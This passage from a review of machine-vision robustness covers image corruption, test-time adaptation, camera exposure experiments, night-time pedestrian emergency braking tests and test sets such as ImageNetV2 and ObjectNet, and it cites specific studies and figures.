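The simulation darkens the picture without simulating the camera's response. Many real cameras would compensate automatically, as in the robot-arm experiment, and produce a brighter image with more noise or blur. Vinaykumar and Kamasani have not separated the effect of darkness from that of noise. They also ran YOLOv11 on 300 real drone images taken at dusk or night, and it found 2 of the 759 people in them. But those images show lit city streets rather than open country, and without daytime images of the same streets, it is unclear how much of the failure was due to darkness.

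Further training on SARD images darkened at the two milder settings raised recall in the darkest setting from zero to 19% for YOLOv11, 12% for Faster R-CNN and 6% for RT-DETR, so even the darkest images still contained some usable information. Averaged over the other corruptions, recall rose by 3.7 points for Faster R-CNN but fell by 1.9 for YOLOv11 and 4.3 for RT-DETR. On the real night images, the retrained YOLOv11 found 4 people instead of 2.

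An operator would have trouble noticing any of these failures, because the remaining boxes mostly stayed on the right person, and a frame in which the detector misses everyone has no boxes, just like a frame with nobody in it.

### Chat models

Blurring an image can change a multimodal chat model's answer or only its confidence in it. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 such models on 849 multiple-choice questions, using 19 types of image corruption at five levels of severity. They recorded the score each model gave every option, so they could only test models that make these scores available.

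Corrupting the images lowered average accuracy from 52.0% to 44.7%. It turned 23% of the originally right answers wrong and 10% of the originally wrong answers right. Sui and colleagues regard most of these corrections as instability rather than better vision, since they became more common as the images got worse. Blur most often turned right answers wrong.

Qwen2.5-VL was the most accurate model on clean images, but its accuracy also fell the most on corrupted images, from 66.7% to 55.2%. Falcon2's accuracy fell the least, from 44.1% to 40.1%. Falcon2 was still 15 points less accurate than Qwen2.5-VL on the corrupted images, so the size of the drop alone is a poor basis for choosing a model.

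The researchers emphasise that a model can keep giving the right answer while becoming less confident in it. In their data, confidence in answers that stayed right fell only slightly, by about 2 percentage points on average.

These figures probably overstate how much accuracy falls on ordinary questions. Sui and colleagues picked the 849 questions from a pool of 4,000, favouring those on which three small models changed their answers when the images were corrupted. This makes differences between models easier to see but leaves out many questions that corruption hardly affects.

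### Training on altered images

One remedy for a model that fails on altered images is to add such images to its training data, a form of data augmentation. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test corruptions because the scores would overstate how well a model performs on new ones. They supply four other corruptions for use during development, including speckle noise and spattered mud or rain.

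One early method repaints training photographs in the textures of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicts the label and the network has to rely more on shape. Adding repainted images lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 69.3%. When Michaelis and colleagues did the same for their detector, its mAP on corrupted Cityscapes images rose from 12.2% to 17.2%, while its score on ordinary images barely changed, from 36.4% to 36.3%. The gain was smaller on real photographs taken at night, where a detector trained on daytime driving scenes improved from 21.5% to 22.5%.

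AugMix, a method from 2019, works as follows:

1. The program makes several copies of a training image and puts each through a short random chain of simple operations, such as rotating it or reducing the number of colours.
2. It blends the copies with random weights and then mixes the blend with the original image.
3. It repeats this to get a second altered version.
4. An extra term in the loss penalises the network if its answers for the original and the two altered versions differ.

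Later methods produce stronger alterations. DeepAugment passes photographs through an image-processing network with random errors in its weights. Kar and colleagues found that adding DeepAugment to AugMix reduced errors on ImageNet-C much more than on their three-dimensional corruptions. ANT, which trains the network on deliberately difficult noise, beat AugMix on ImageNet-C but only matched it on the three-dimensional set. Part of the progress on ImageNet-C was therefore specific to that test. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie had already found in 2021 that augmentations worked best on corruptions that resembled them.

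Models trained on web images may see the kinds of distortion used in ImageNet-C during training, even if nobody intends it. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a huge collection of captioned web pictures, and easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed ones. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean only that the model has seen such pictures before. Li and colleagues designed six distortions that hardly occur on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with stickers.

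The researchers then trained one large vision transformer on about 336,000 images with the same distortions as the test images. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics, from 51% to 94% on vertical lines and from 25% to 67% on stickers. The distorted images therefore contained enough information to support this higher accuracy. The gains also show how much a score can rise when a model is trained on the distortions used to test it.

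Nineteen students sorted the same kinds of images into 16 classes in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to view each one. The best model clearly beat the best student on three of the six distortions and was about level on the others, although the students did better on the strongest vertical lines. By this measure, the best models are now at least as robust as people. However, the distortions are deliberately unnatural, so a good score on mosaics is weak evidence that a model can recognize objects in fog.

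### Adapting a model while it is in use

ImageNet-C tests a model without giving it a chance to adapt to each type of corruption. In practice, a camera may record the same fog for hours, and a model could adjust to it. The survey *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes critics who argue that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications for this reason. Test-time adaptation makes this adjustment by changing the model during use, without labels.

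The standard method of adapting a model to new images lowers the entropy of its answers. Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, is high when the probability is spread over many classes and zero when one class has all of it. With two classes, probabilities of 60% and 40% give an entropy of 0.67, and 90% and 10% give 0.33. As *WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) describes, the model classifies a batch of new images, and a program computes the average entropy of its answers and slightly adjusts some of the weights to reduce it. The process repeats with the next batch. The method relies on the observation that a mild shift in the images often makes a model less confident without changing its top answer, so making it more confident usually moves it toward the correct answer.

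Entropy-based adaptation increases a model's confidence in its top answer even when that answer is wrong. Kim, Hwang and Cho (2026), in *Bridging CLIP with DINO*, observed this with CLIP on ImageNet-C. After adaptation, many of CLIP's wrong answers had a confidence above 95%, and its accuracy was 25.2%. In the extreme case, a model can reduce its entropy to zero by giving every image the same label with full confidence.

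Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, compared 23 methods under one protocol. They sort them into three families:

- **Changing parameters.** The program adjusts a small part of the model, such as the text prompt or the normalisation layers, often by reducing entropy.
- **Keeping a memory.** The model stays fixed. The program stores features of earlier test images that it classified confidently and compares new images with them.
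- **Refining each answer.** Nothing carries over between images. The program classifies many cropped or altered copies of one image and combines the most confident answers.

Without adaptation, CLIP correctly classified 66.7% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 25.5% of corrupted ones. The best of 23 adaptation methods, which changes parameters, reached 30.9% on the corrupted images, recovering about 5 of the 41 points lost. Seven methods did worse than no adaptation, and two of those fell to about 4%. The same two had improved CLIP by 5 and 8 points on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, so a method that helps with one kind of shift may not help with another.

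Taking more steps to adapt the model to each image improved accuracy only slightly. On one test set, going from 1 step to 20 raised a well-known method's accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1% but took 15 times as long. Giving the method more altered copies of each image brought a similar gain with a single step.

Researchers have proposed several ways to stop errors from reinforcing themselves. Kim and colleagues average CLIP's scores with those of a classifier based on DINOv2, a network trained on images without text. They also skip the sharpening step for the least confident predictions in each batch, and reward the model for spreading its answers over many classes. On ImageNet-C, the combination beat the best competing method they tested by 4.8 points. The reward for spreading answers suits ImageNet-C, where all classes are equally common, but it could do harm in damage mapping, where most buildings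 in a batch may well be intact.

Huzaifa and colleagues instead have a person label an occasional image. Their program requests one label in at most half of the batches, or fewer than 1 in 100 images at their usual batch size of 64. It does so when the model's confidence is fairly high for much of the batch, and selects the image whose prediction has moved furthest from its recent average. On one set of shifted images, the average error was 57.2%, compared with 58.0% for an earlier method that used a label in every batch.

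## Laboratory and test-track experiments with real cameras

In a laboratory, researchers can change the light or the camera settings and photograph the same scene again. This captures the camera's response to a darker room, which digitally darkening an image leaves out. On a test track, they test a whole product, such as a car that should brake for pedestrians. Both methods take much longer than altering image files, so most experiments cover only a few kinds of scene, one camera or a handful of cars.

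### One picture under many camera settings

This line of research started with ImageNet-ES, a dataset introduced in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024). They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures, ten from each of 200 classes, on a large screen in a dark room. They photographed each picture with the ceiling lamps on and off. Under each lighting condition, they took five shots with automatic exposure and others across a grid of manual settings for shutter speed, aperture and ISO (the camera's gain setting). This produced 202,000 photographs. The test half uses 27 manual settings per picture.

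| Model | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

With automatic exposure, ResNet-50 lost 54 points. Baek and colleagues point out that camera makers tune automatic exposure for human viewers rather than for models. Automatic exposure may also have worked poorly because the screen was bright and its surroundings dark, a problem that would be specific to this studio. The researchers chose the settings in the last column after checking the answers, so no real system achieved those scores, but they show that the camera could capture enough information for ResNet-50 to reach 80%. At its best setting, EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional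 network, scored higher than OpenCLIP-h did with automatic exposure, although OpenCLIP-h has about 120 times as many parameters.

No single setting suited both lighting conditions. Switching the lamps changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points with automatic exposure, and by up to 18.2 points with a fixed manual setting.

Fine-tuning on digitally altered images did not improve accuracy on these photographs. When the researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix, its accuracy rose from 51.7% to 57.4% on ImageNet-C but fell from 50.4% to 49.1% on ImageNet-ES. Adding real photographs from the studio worked better, raising ImageNet-ES accuracy from 49.6% to 55.8%. However, the training and test photographs came from the same screen, camera and room, so some of that gain may not carry over to another studio. A ready-made ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 11 points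 higher than the plain version on the manual settings, but the paper lists a larger pretraining dataset for it, which may explain the difference.

### Why out-of-distribution detectors failed

An out-of-distribution detector scores how closely an image resembles the training images, so that a system can withhold an answer or refer the image to a person when the resemblance is too weak. Most are designed to catch unfamiliar content, such as a texture that belongs to none of the model's classes. In ImageNet-ES the content is familiar and only its appearance has changed. The detectors' scores for these photographs covered the whole range from familiar to unfamiliar. Labelling all the photographs familiar, or all of them unfamiliar, would be a mistake, because EfficientNet-B0, the model in this test, could still classify many but not all of them.

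Baek and colleagues tested whether five detectors accepted the photographs that the model classified correctly and rejected the ones it got wrong. ViM, a recent method that uses an image's features, was the best of the five at catching unfamiliar content. On ImageNet-ES it was one of the two worst, and it accepted many photographs taken at settings where the model's accuracy was close to zero. An older method that uses only the model's confidence in its top answer did better. None of the five excelled at both tasks, so a detector that scores well on unfamiliar objects may still accept badly lit photographs of familiar objects that the model gets wrong.

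### Letting the model choose the exposure

If confidence indicates which photographs a model can handle, a camera could use it to choose its settings. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, built a system called Lens that works as follows:

1. A selection rule picks some or all of the available combinations of shutter speed, aperture and ISO.
2. The camera photographs the scene once with each combination.
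3. The model classifies all the photographs in one batch.
4. Lens keeps the photograph with the highest softmax confidence and uses the model's answer for it.

Lens needs no labels and does not change the model's weights, but it can fail when the model is overconfident. If the model classifies a donkey as "donkey" with 68% confidence at one exposure and as "horse" with 89% confidence at another, Lens outputs "horse".

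Because a screen emits light and most objects only reflect it, the researchers printed 1,000 of the pictures and photographed the prints under six combinations of two lamps. The resulting 192,000 photographs form ImageNet-ES Diverse. Across 12 model versions, average accuracy with automatic exposure was 59.8% on the screen photographs and 34.2% on the prints. Lens raised these averages to 85.6% and 59.8%. The paper's headline gain of 47.58 points is over randomly chosen settings, and the largest gain over automatic exposure was 46.5 points. A single fixed setting, chosen with hindsight for all models and both collections, reached 58.3% on the prints. Much of the gain on the prints may therefore have come from avoiding poor automatic exposures, and little from tailoring the setting to each scene.

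EfficientNet-B0 reached 77.8% accuracy on the screen photographs when Lens used confidence, but only 56% to 61% when Lens used one of four out-of-distribution scores instead. Lens also beat three test-time adaptation methods, although it had 27 photographs of every scene and they had only automatic exposures.

Capturing all 27 photographs took 2.41 seconds, in which a car at 40 km/h travels 27 metres. Using only the 18 quickest settings cut the time to 0.16 seconds. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy did not fall on the screen photographs, but on the prints it fell from 39.6% to 31.4%, because fast shutter speeds suit a glowing screen better than a print.

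In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the risk of overconfidence by combining several exposures. Their program selects the photographs whose features are statistically closest to those of ordinary ImageNet pictures, discards the least certain predictions and takes a vote among the rest. CLIP's accuracy on the screen photographs was 49.0% with automatic exposure, 82.5% with Lens and 87.9% with the vote. On the prints, the figures were 37.7%, 61.1% and 67.3%. Digitally varying the brightness and colour of the automatic exposures could not replace taking new photographs, and with one adaptation method it lowered accuracy on the screen photographs from 55.7% to 49.7%. They recommend their method for fixed cameras and static scenes, such as in industrial inspection.

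A later experiment casts doubt on how widely these gains apply. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, printed 20 of the same 1,000 pictures and photographed them in four ways, varying print size and zoom. They also photographed scale models of a dog, two cars and a frog. The table gives average accuracy over 12 image-recognition model versions. In the last column, a model counts as right if it gives the right answer at any of the manual exposures.

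| Photographs | Automatic exposure | Lens | Any exposure right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES Diverse, same 20 pictures | 28.4% | 49.0% | 74.6% |
| Small print, wide view | 53.9% | 52.3% | 79.2% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% | 81.3% |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3% | 85.1% | 94.7% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% | 95.8% |
| Scale models | 62.5% | 51.4% | 97.9% |

Lens had no average advantage in any of the new set-ups, but it still helped some models. With the small print and wide view, for example, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 20% to 33%. Enlarging the print raised accuracy with automatic exposure by 32 percentage points, so print size affected accuracy more than Lens did. The original automatic-exposure photographs look darker and blurrier than the new ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the original camera may have set its exposure for the white page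 around a small picture, but they could not check this without the uncropped photographs.

Twenty prints and four objects are too few to settle how useful Lens is, but the results suggest that it helps most where automatic exposure does badly. The evidence for the vote by Im and colleagues is also too limited, since they tested it only on the two original collections.

Yuan and colleagues see the last column as evidence that better camera control could still improve accuracy a lot. The column probably overstates the possible improvement, because a model with many attempts has more chances to be right by luck. A model that guessed at random among 200 classes for each of 27 photographs would be right at least once 13% of the time. The scale models had 288 exposures each, and for the dog, any of 118 ImageNet dog classes counted as correct.

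### Real objects, from nearly black to nearly white

In *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) used no screens or prints. They first examined the camera settings used in 13 common image collections, which together hold more than a billion images. Only 44.7 million of the images had a record of shutter speed, aperture and ISO. A few settings were very common among these images, most of which showed well-lit rooms or outdoor scenes, and 50% to 80% were taken with automatic exposure. Models are therefore trained on few badly exposed images, although the images without records could differ.

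The researchers then photographed 100 table-top scenes, each with two to five objects of one kind, such as cups, laptops or phones. The table stood in a blacked-out room in front of a plain grey cloth. They lit the scenes at either 1,000 lux, roughly as bright as an overcast day, or 10 lux, roughly as bright as twilight, and varied the shutter speed from 1/4000 of a second to 30 seconds. After discarding photographs that were almost entirely black or white, they had 37,558 left.

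Different settings can give equally bright images. Photographers summarise them in an exposure value:

EV = log₂(N²/t) − log₂(ISO/100)

Here N is the f-number, which is larger for a narrower aperture, and t is the exposure time in seconds. Changing the EV by one, called a stop, halves or doubles the brightness. At f/8, 1/125 of a second at ISO 100 has the same EV as 1/250 of a second at ISO 200, but the second image is made with half as much light and is therefore noisier.

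Kotseruba and Tsotsos tested 23 classifiers, and only two matched their ImageNet accuracy over the whole collection. Within two stops of the best exposure, eight of the ten best classifiers did at least as well as on ImageNet, so their loss came mostly from exposure. Models trained on ImageNet also often failed on modern phones, because most ImageNet photographs date from before 2009. Large models with more training data performed best. One convolutional network, trained with CLIP's method on two billion captioned pictures, stayed above 70% accuracy on images that were nearly all black or all white.

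Small differences in camera settings also changed the classifiers' answers. The researchers grouped photographs of the same scene with equal exposure and counted a group as unstable if the standard deviation of the model's scores exceeded their mean. Even for the five best classifiers, nearly 10% of groups were unstable. When answers are scored as right or wrong, a group meets this criterion only if the model is right on some of the photographs but fewer than half. A group in which the model is right on 60% of the photographs would count as stable, so the true inconsistency is probably greater.

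The 16 object detectors were more sensitive to exposure than the classifiers, and their scores began to fall even within the well-exposed range. Most of the loss came from missed or misclassified objects, and the detectors placed their bounding boxes fairly well. Classifiers did worse on underexposed images than on overexposed ones, while detectors did worse on overexposed images.

In a comparison test, 43 volunteers viewed 8,600 of the photographs for 0.2 seconds each and answered the same questions as the chat models about what the objects were and how many there were. Across all exposure levels, the best model, Qwen2-VL-7B, was right 77% of the time and people 66%. On well-exposed photographs, people were right 89% of the time and the best model 80%. People did well on overexposed images but dropped to chance when an image was more than three stops too dark, because it looked almost black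 on the monitor. A model receives the pixel values directly and can probably use differences too small for a person to see on a screen. Qwen2-VL dates from 2024, so the comparison may not hold for current models.

All the photographs came from one Canon camera and showed still objects against a plain background. The experiment isolates the effect of exposure well, but it leaves out moving objects, cluttered streets and the small sensors of phones and webcams.

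### Braking for a pedestrian in the dark

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or both to detect an obstacle, and applies the brakes if the driver does not react. On a test track, a motorised platform pulls a dummy with moving legs across the car's path, and instruments record how much the car slows. The result depends on both recognition and braking, so a car may hit the dummy because the camera missed it, because the software recognised it too late, or because the software applied the brakes too late after recognising it.

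The test result also depends on the car's speed. A car braking at 9 metres per second squared needs v²/(2 × 9) metres to stop, where v is its speed in metres per second. This is about 7 metres from 40 km/h and 15 metres from 60 km/h, so a system that always recognises the dummy at 10 metres would pass at 40 km/h and fail at 60 km/h.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation that rates cars, published its first night ratings in *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022). A pedestrian dummy crossed the road in front of cars travelling at 12 and 25 mph (19 and 40 km/h), or stood near the edge of the lane as cars approached at 25 and 37 mph (40 and 60 km/h). The surrounding light stayed below 1 lux, about as bright as a full moon. Of 23 vehicles, 19 had earned one of the two highest ratings in daylight, but only 11 did so at night. Four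 earned no credit, and in several tests they barely slowed or did not slow at all. Only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided the dummy in every night test, with both low and high beams. Three vehicles relied on radar alone, and IIHS calculated their night ratings from daylight tests.

Comparing the same car under different light helps to separate recognition from braking, because the brakes and tyres stay the same. In *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark*, IIHS describes such a comparison for a small group of vehicles. Darkness generally lowered their ratings from superior, the highest, to advanced with high beams and basic with low beams. The Volkswagen Taos, which used only radar, did about as well in the dark as by day, which suggests that the cameras caused the loss in the others. But the Taos was also the worst performer in daylight.

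*Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* (Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in a larger analysis of 5,894 IIHS test runs with 212 vehicles. On average, the systems responded later and slowed the car less at night with low beams than by day or with high beams. The researchers left out runs in which the brakes never engaged, so the figures exclude the worst failures.

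The American Automobile Association's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) repeated the association's 2019 night test with recent versions of the same four models: the Honda Accord, Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3. Each car drove at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing its path. The cars avoided the dummy in 60% of runs, up from none in 2019, although results differed between models.

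### Reflective clothing

Most track tests use a dummy in standard clothes, so a system could do well on the test and still fail to recognise a pedestrian dressed differently. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested this with three 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h. The dummy crossed from either side of the road in black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. Such strips help drivers recognise human movement. The researchers set the crosswalk lighting to 0, 10 or 20 lux. US authorities recommend 20 lux.

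The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. The table gives the average speed reduction for the Honda and the Mazda with low beams, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

| Car and crosswalk lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
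| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The Subaru stopped in time in every run but one, while the other two cars did not slow at all for the dummy with reflective strips, under any lighting. Kidd and Spivey suggest that those two cars' systems may have processed the strips as separate pieces instead of one human form. The Subaru's results show that at least one set of sensors captured enough information to detect the dummy, so the other cars' failures look like brittleness, although differences between the cars' cameras and radar could also explain them.

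Each figure in the table is based on at most six runs, so it may be chance that the Honda did worse with white clothing at 20 lux than at 10 lux. Collision rates also don't reflect impact speed. A car that cuts its speed by 84% from 40 km/h still hits at about 6 km/h, and this counts as a collision just as a full-speed impact does.

The CR-V had earned an advanced rating, the second highest, in the earlier IIHS night test, where the dummy wore a black shirt and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that carmakers may design systems too narrowly around a standard dummy, and they recommend varying its clothing in official tests.

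Road workers usually wear reflective strips on fluorescent orange or yellow material, not on black. AAA tested its four cars with a dummy dressed this way. The cars avoided the dummy in 95% of daytime runs, according to a fact sheet by AAA (2025). At night, some cars avoided it more often than when it wore ordinary clothes, while others failed to detect it at all.

### What carmakers must now achieve at night

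In May 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted FMVSS 127, a safety standard that requires automatic emergency braking. New cars and light trucks must comply by September 1, 2029, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* by the law firm Nelson Mullins. They must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. IIHS had asked for the darkness requirement, but its president called the wait until 2029 unnecessary (Carrier Management, 2024).

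In November 2024, NHTSA amended its automatic emergency braking standard to correct an error in the test with a hidden pedestrian, and rejected other requests for changes (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). It delayed the amendment's effective date in a 2025 notice of the same title. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, has asked a federal appeals court to review the standard.

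IIHS ratings already put pressure on carmakers, because a 2026 model needs a good rating in the current test to earn the organisation's highest award. In that test, described in IIHS's *Front crash prevention*, both adult scenarios take place in the dark, with three runs at each speed, and only the child scenario takes place by day. The 2026 Mazda CX-5 has earned the award, according to IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026). That suggests progress since the 2023 model, but the award does not show whether the car now brakes for a pedestrian in reflective strips.

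## Newly collected test sets and comparisons of many models

Researchers can also test a model on new photographs of familiar kinds of objects. These test sets cover far more variety than one laboratory or test track, and anyone can run hundreds of models on them. But the new photographs usually differ from the old ones in many ways at once, so a loss of accuracy is easier to measure than to explain.

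### Repeating the ImageNet procedure

By 2019, developers had spent almost a decade tuning models on the same ImageNet photographs, which may have inflated the scores. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They searched Flickr for pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Paid online workers looked at 48 candidates at a time and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. For each of the 1,000 classes, the researchers chose ten pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the original photographs.

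All the models did worse on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 points in most cases.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

With 10,000 pictures, the margin of error is only about one point. Overuse of the old test set is also an unlikely cause. Developers of later models had more opportunity to tune them to it, so those models should have lost more, but they lost slightly less. The scores lie close to a straight line:

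accuracy on ImageNetV2 = 1.11 × accuracy on ImageNet − 20.2

For ResNet-152, this gives 66.7%, close to the actual 67.0%. Recht and colleagues can't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount. They found a similar pattern with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, where accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points.

They also offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose each picture has a difficulty, and difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If a classifier has skill s, its accuracy is

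Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With σ = 1 and μ = 0, classifiers with skills of 1 and 1.5 score 76% and 86%. If the new pictures are harder, with μ = 0.5, the scores fall to 64% and 76%. The order stays the same and the better classifier loses less, as with the real models. Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration and do not claim that it is the true explanation.

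### How much of the drop came from choosing the pictures

Recht and colleagues made two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates, changing only the rule for choosing pictures. They checked the labels by hand in all three sets.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original photographs | 73% | −11.8 |
| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 |
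| Ten most often selected per class | 93% | +2.1 |

The choice of rule changed accuracy by about 14 points, as much as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and a few networks of similar accuracy. A drop on a new test set therefore depends heavily on how its makers chose the pictures.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that the matching went wrong because ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable a picture is. Suppose that half of all people would select an unclear picture and 90% would select a clear one. Suppose also that 80% of the Flickr candidates but only 20% of the ImageNet photographs are unclear. If 7 of 10 workers selected a picture, then on average 54% of all people would select it if it came from Flickr, and 76% would select it if it came from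 ImageNet. Matching pictures on "7 out of 10" therefore makes the new set harder.

To test this, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the ImageNet photographs and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, although the original matching should have made them nearly equal. Correcting for the difference reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. A statistical model that also allows for noise in the new frequencies reduced the drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

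Another group attributes the drop in accuracy to how answers are scored. ImageNet gives every photograph one label, so a model that answers "keyboard" for a desk with a keyboard on it may be marked wrong. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) found more than one valid label for about 48% of ImageNetV2 pictures and 16% of ImageNet photographs. They tested 315 models, which lost roughly 6 to 14 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2 under ordinary scoring. When any valid label counted as right, the drops ranged from 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point.

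However, the extra labels for the two sets came from different annotation projects, so part of the gap between 48% and 16% may reflect more generous labelling of ImageNetV2. Anzaku and colleagues cite an earlier project that examined 1,000 pictures from each set and estimated 34.4% for ImageNetV2 and 30.0% for ImageNet, a difference of only about 4 points.

That project, *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* by Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), also compared models with people. Five of the researchers trained themselves on the 1,000 classes and then labelled 1,000 pictures from each set, mixed together. Any valid label counted as right.

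| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| Best model, trained on a billion Instagram pictures | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Lowest-scoring person | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Highest-scoring person on ImageNet | 97.3% | 96.5% |

Each person's scores on the two test sets were within one point of each other, while all the models lost 5 to 8 points on the new one. The new pictures therefore contain enough information to avoid most of the models' loss. Five experts are a small sample, and three of them had reviewed labels for the test pictures more than six months earlier. The other two had not, and they did equally well on both sets.

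Neither explanation seems to account for the whole drop. The two probably overlap, because workers may be less likely to select a crowded picture for any single class. Their effects therefore can't simply be added. The true loss is probably a few points for most models, well below the original 11 to 14.

### ObjectNet: unusual angles and rooms

People mostly upload photographs that they like, so collections from the web show chairs upright, from the front and in tidy rooms. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues instead asked online workers to photograph objects at home. A phone app specified the room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations of the object. It showed the pose with a plain box rather than an example photograph, which could have influenced the choice of object. The researchers kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs. These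 show 313 classes of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

On the shared classes, six networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. ResNet-152 correctly classified 29% of the photographs. In a pilot test, seven people recognised about 95% of the objects.

To find the cause, Barbu and colleagues ranked the rooms, rotations and viewpoints for each class from best to worst and averaged the results. The accuracy gap between best and worst was about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. This method exaggerates the gaps, so it is weak evidence about any single factor. Each class has about 160 photographs, or about 40 per room, so a model that is right 30% of the time in every room would still show a gap of about 15 points between its best and worst rooms by chance.

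The problem is hard to fix with a little extra training. Retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on 16 ObjectNet photographs per class raised its accuracy on the shared classes from 29% to 45%, and using 64 per class raised it to only 50%.

Clutter accounts for part of the loss. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, drew boxes around the labelled objects in the 18,574 photographs from classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Six networks were 20 to 30 points more accurate on the cropped pictures than on the whole photographs. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27% to 70%. The gain over the published results was only about 10 points, because Borji's scores on whole photographs were lower than the published ones. Even if cropping added 30 points to the best published score, that score would still be at least 15 points below accuracy on ImageNet. Borji also found some wrong labels and some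 objects that people could hardly recognise, so a perfect score on ObjectNet is not possible.

All the objects are household items that a person can safely pick up, so the results don't directly apply to cars or buildings.

### Hard photographs, artworks and sketches

Three other test sets appear in almost every comparison:

- **ImageNet-A** contains real photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. Its makers collected labelled pictures from Flickr, the nature site iNaturalist and other websites and kept only those that a ResNet-50 got wrong.
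- **ImageNet-R** shows 200 classes as paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions.
- **ImageNet-Sketch** consists of sketches and line drawings of ImageNet classes.

The pictures in ImageNet-A were chosen with the help of a ResNet-50, so similar networks score close to zero on them. These scores are a poor measure of how hard the pictures are for other models. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet were close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. Fast progress on ImageNet-A is therefore partly a result of how it was built.

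### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues compared 204 models under 213 test conditions. Some conditions used unmodified pictures, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and video frames. Others used digitally altered pictures, including those with ImageNet-C corruptions.

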